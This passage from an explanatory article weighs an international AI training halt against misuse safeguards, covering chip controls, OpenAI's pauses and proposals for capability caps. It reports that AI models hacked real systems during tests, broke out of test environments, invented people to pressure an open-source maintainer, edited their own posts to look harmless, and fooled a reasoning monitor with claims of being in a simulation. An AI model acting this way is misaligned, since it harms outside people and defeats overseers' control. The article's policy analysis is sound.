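Barnett recommends steps that would keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keep chip production concentrated. The United States and China could also begin exchanging information about their data centres. These steps would cost much less than a halt and would also help enforce milder rules, such as a requirement to train models with certain safety techniques.

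### What would happen to misuse

A halt would stop attackers from getting better models, including open-weight ones. Toner's adaptation buffer would then last as long as the halt. Open-source maintainers could work through their backlog of reported flaws without a more capable hacking model appearing every few months.

Attackers would keep the models they already have, though, and could learn to use them better. The UK AI Security Institute has found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Criminals could therefore become more dangerous during a halt without anyone training a new model.

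They could also keep removing safeguards. Undoing the filtering of Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/400 of the level at which the treaty would require approval. The treaty also exempts safe AI for narrow purposes, so governments would need a separate rule for biological design tools that could help make a weapon.

If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, a limit on training would come too late. Barnett explains that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Governments would then have to monitor inference, either by looking for prohibited work such as weapons development or allowing chips to run only approved models. The first option is a misuse safeguard, much like Anthropic's account monitoring, but applied to every sufficiently large computer.

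Governments couldn't solve this by ordering the developer to delete the model. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that they are all gone.

The 16-chip limit would help a little with open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 35 chips, so an unregistered cluster would struggle to run it. But Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 16 H100s.

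Barnett assumes that existing models aren't dangerous enough to need inference monitoring. That assumption has weakened as AI companies automate more of their own research, because Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a harmful successor. If an existing model already meets that definition, a halt would have to begin with the more intrusive controls.

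MIRI's own ratings suggest that misuse alone is a weak reason to choose a halt. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four futures. It rates the risk of misuse as high if governments keep regulating lightly, but low if there is a halt, if the US government takes over AI development, or if rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Only the halt also gets a low rating for loss of control.

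### Harm without a malicious user

Supporters of a halt find misuse safeguards insufficient mainly because AI can do harm that no user intends. In 2026, several models caused such harm during tests of their hacking skills.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information in a fictional network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

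- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the test allowed the attack.
- An internal research model broke into several outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test, the model usually continued.
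- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic doubts that this explains its behaviour, because the model had plenty of evidence that it was not in one. When researchers replayed the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to hide what they did.

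The UK institute's tests went wrong in a different way. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would have the same resources as a human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's continuous effort, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

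Vetting users could not have prevented either set of incidents, but Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking filter would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In both sets of tests, the evaluators had switched such filters off to measure the models' full abilities. AI companies will need to do that for as long as they test dangerous skills.

Isolating the tests from the internet would also have prevented these incidents, with far less disruption than a halt. Supporters of a halt are more worried about future models that can defeat such precautions. Some evidence supports this concern. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that, after a separate incident, OpenAI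 concluded that isolated environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models.

Newer models don't consistently behave better or worse than older ones. In Anthropic's simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

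### OpenAI's pauses

In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause in August.

OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time on all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company has added since July. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

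During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence, as used in aviation. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those in aviation.

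The pauses show that a company can stop quickly when it wants to. They did nothing about current misuse, because the public could still use OpenAI's released models. They also didn't bind any competitor, and OpenAI says the second pause hurt its competitive position.

### A cap that rises in steps

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

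A cap with strict requirements could reduce misuse, but OpenAI hasn't set the first limit in its proposal. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. A developer could pass that check and still have poor protection against jailbreaks, so a cap designed to prevent loss of control wouldn't necessarily reduce misuse.

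OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress towards each limit a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the expression inside the brackets, which they call the loss.

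Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but gives three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit. First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training on text. Second, developers can change the loss by altering how they train or test the model. Third, a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

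Four OpenAI models illustrate the first problem. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article:

| Model | Loss after initial training | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

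A cap based on the loss after initial training would have the same problem with misuse. Post-training made Kimi K3.1 Pro much better at hacking than Kimi K3, and such a cap might have missed most of that improvement. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. To address misuse, a cap would also need direct tests of skills such as hacking and virology.

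### Objections to a halt

A halt may be impossible to enforce. Smugglers leave few records of where chips go, and states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett replies that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But because of the falling costs Toner describes, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters unless the ban on research also worked, and that ban is probably the hardest part of a halt to verify.

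The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty wouldn't restrain rivals. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the nonproliferation treaty, and that Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. It also opposes a bill promoted by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, and compares the ban to unilateral disarmament.

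MIRI largely agrees about one country pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. They want both countries to stop together but concede that neither government currently wants to. They think understanding the danger would change leaders' minds, which is possible but hard to base a plan on.

The objection about lost benefits is strongest against a halt justified by misuse alone. Suppose a halt causes a five-year delay to a medicine that would save 100,000 lives a year. 500,000 people die as a result. If the halt also makes an attack that would kill 10 million people one percentage point less likely, it saves 100,000 lives on average, so it does more harm than good. But if it makes human extinction one percentage point less likely, it saves more than 80 million lives on average. These figures are invented,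 but they show why people who agree about misuse can disagree about a halt.

Scher and colleagues' proposal would reduce the lost benefits by letting people keep using current models and develop specialised AI, such as self-driving cars. This would preserve much of AI's present value, but not discoveries that need a more capable general model. AI has recently been making many discoveries in mathematics.

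A halt would also concentrate power. Governments would know where every large group of chips was and could question researchers about their work, and a council initially made up of the United States and China would control the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have unrivalled power, and they estimate this could be as few as one to ten people. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon, but the treaty would create its surveillance powers immediately.

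### How a halt compares with misuse safeguards

| | Misuse safeguards | International halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who is burdened | People whose honest work looks dangerous, and companies that run the checks | AI developers and researchers, chip owners, and everyone who would have benefited from better models |
| How reversible it is | A company can loosen a filter within weeks | Governments can lift a halt, but can't recover the lost years |
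| If one country defects | Attackers can use that country's models, while safeguards elsewhere keep working | The halt could fail completely if that country builds superintelligence |
| Harms covered | Deliberate misuse, including with current models, and some harmful acts by the models themselves | Misuse of future models, loss of control, and some risks of war and concentrated power |

The reversibility of a halt is also its supporters' best argument for acting early, because governments that stop too soon can start again. Barnett rates the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and nobody can predict which training run will produce one. The argument is weaker if a halt lasts for decades, because many people would die waiting for treatments that better AI might have found.

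If one country defected from a halt, the effects on misuse and on the risk from superintelligence would differ. Suppose ten countries could train frontier models, nine stop, and the tenth continues but keeps its models to itself. Terrorists would still have fewer new models to misuse, so the halt would achieve much of what it could against them. But it would delay superintelligence only until the tenth country built it. If the tenth country published its models' weights instead, attackers everywhere would get the new capabilities too, and the other nine would again depend on DNA screening, software repairs and other defences outside the model.
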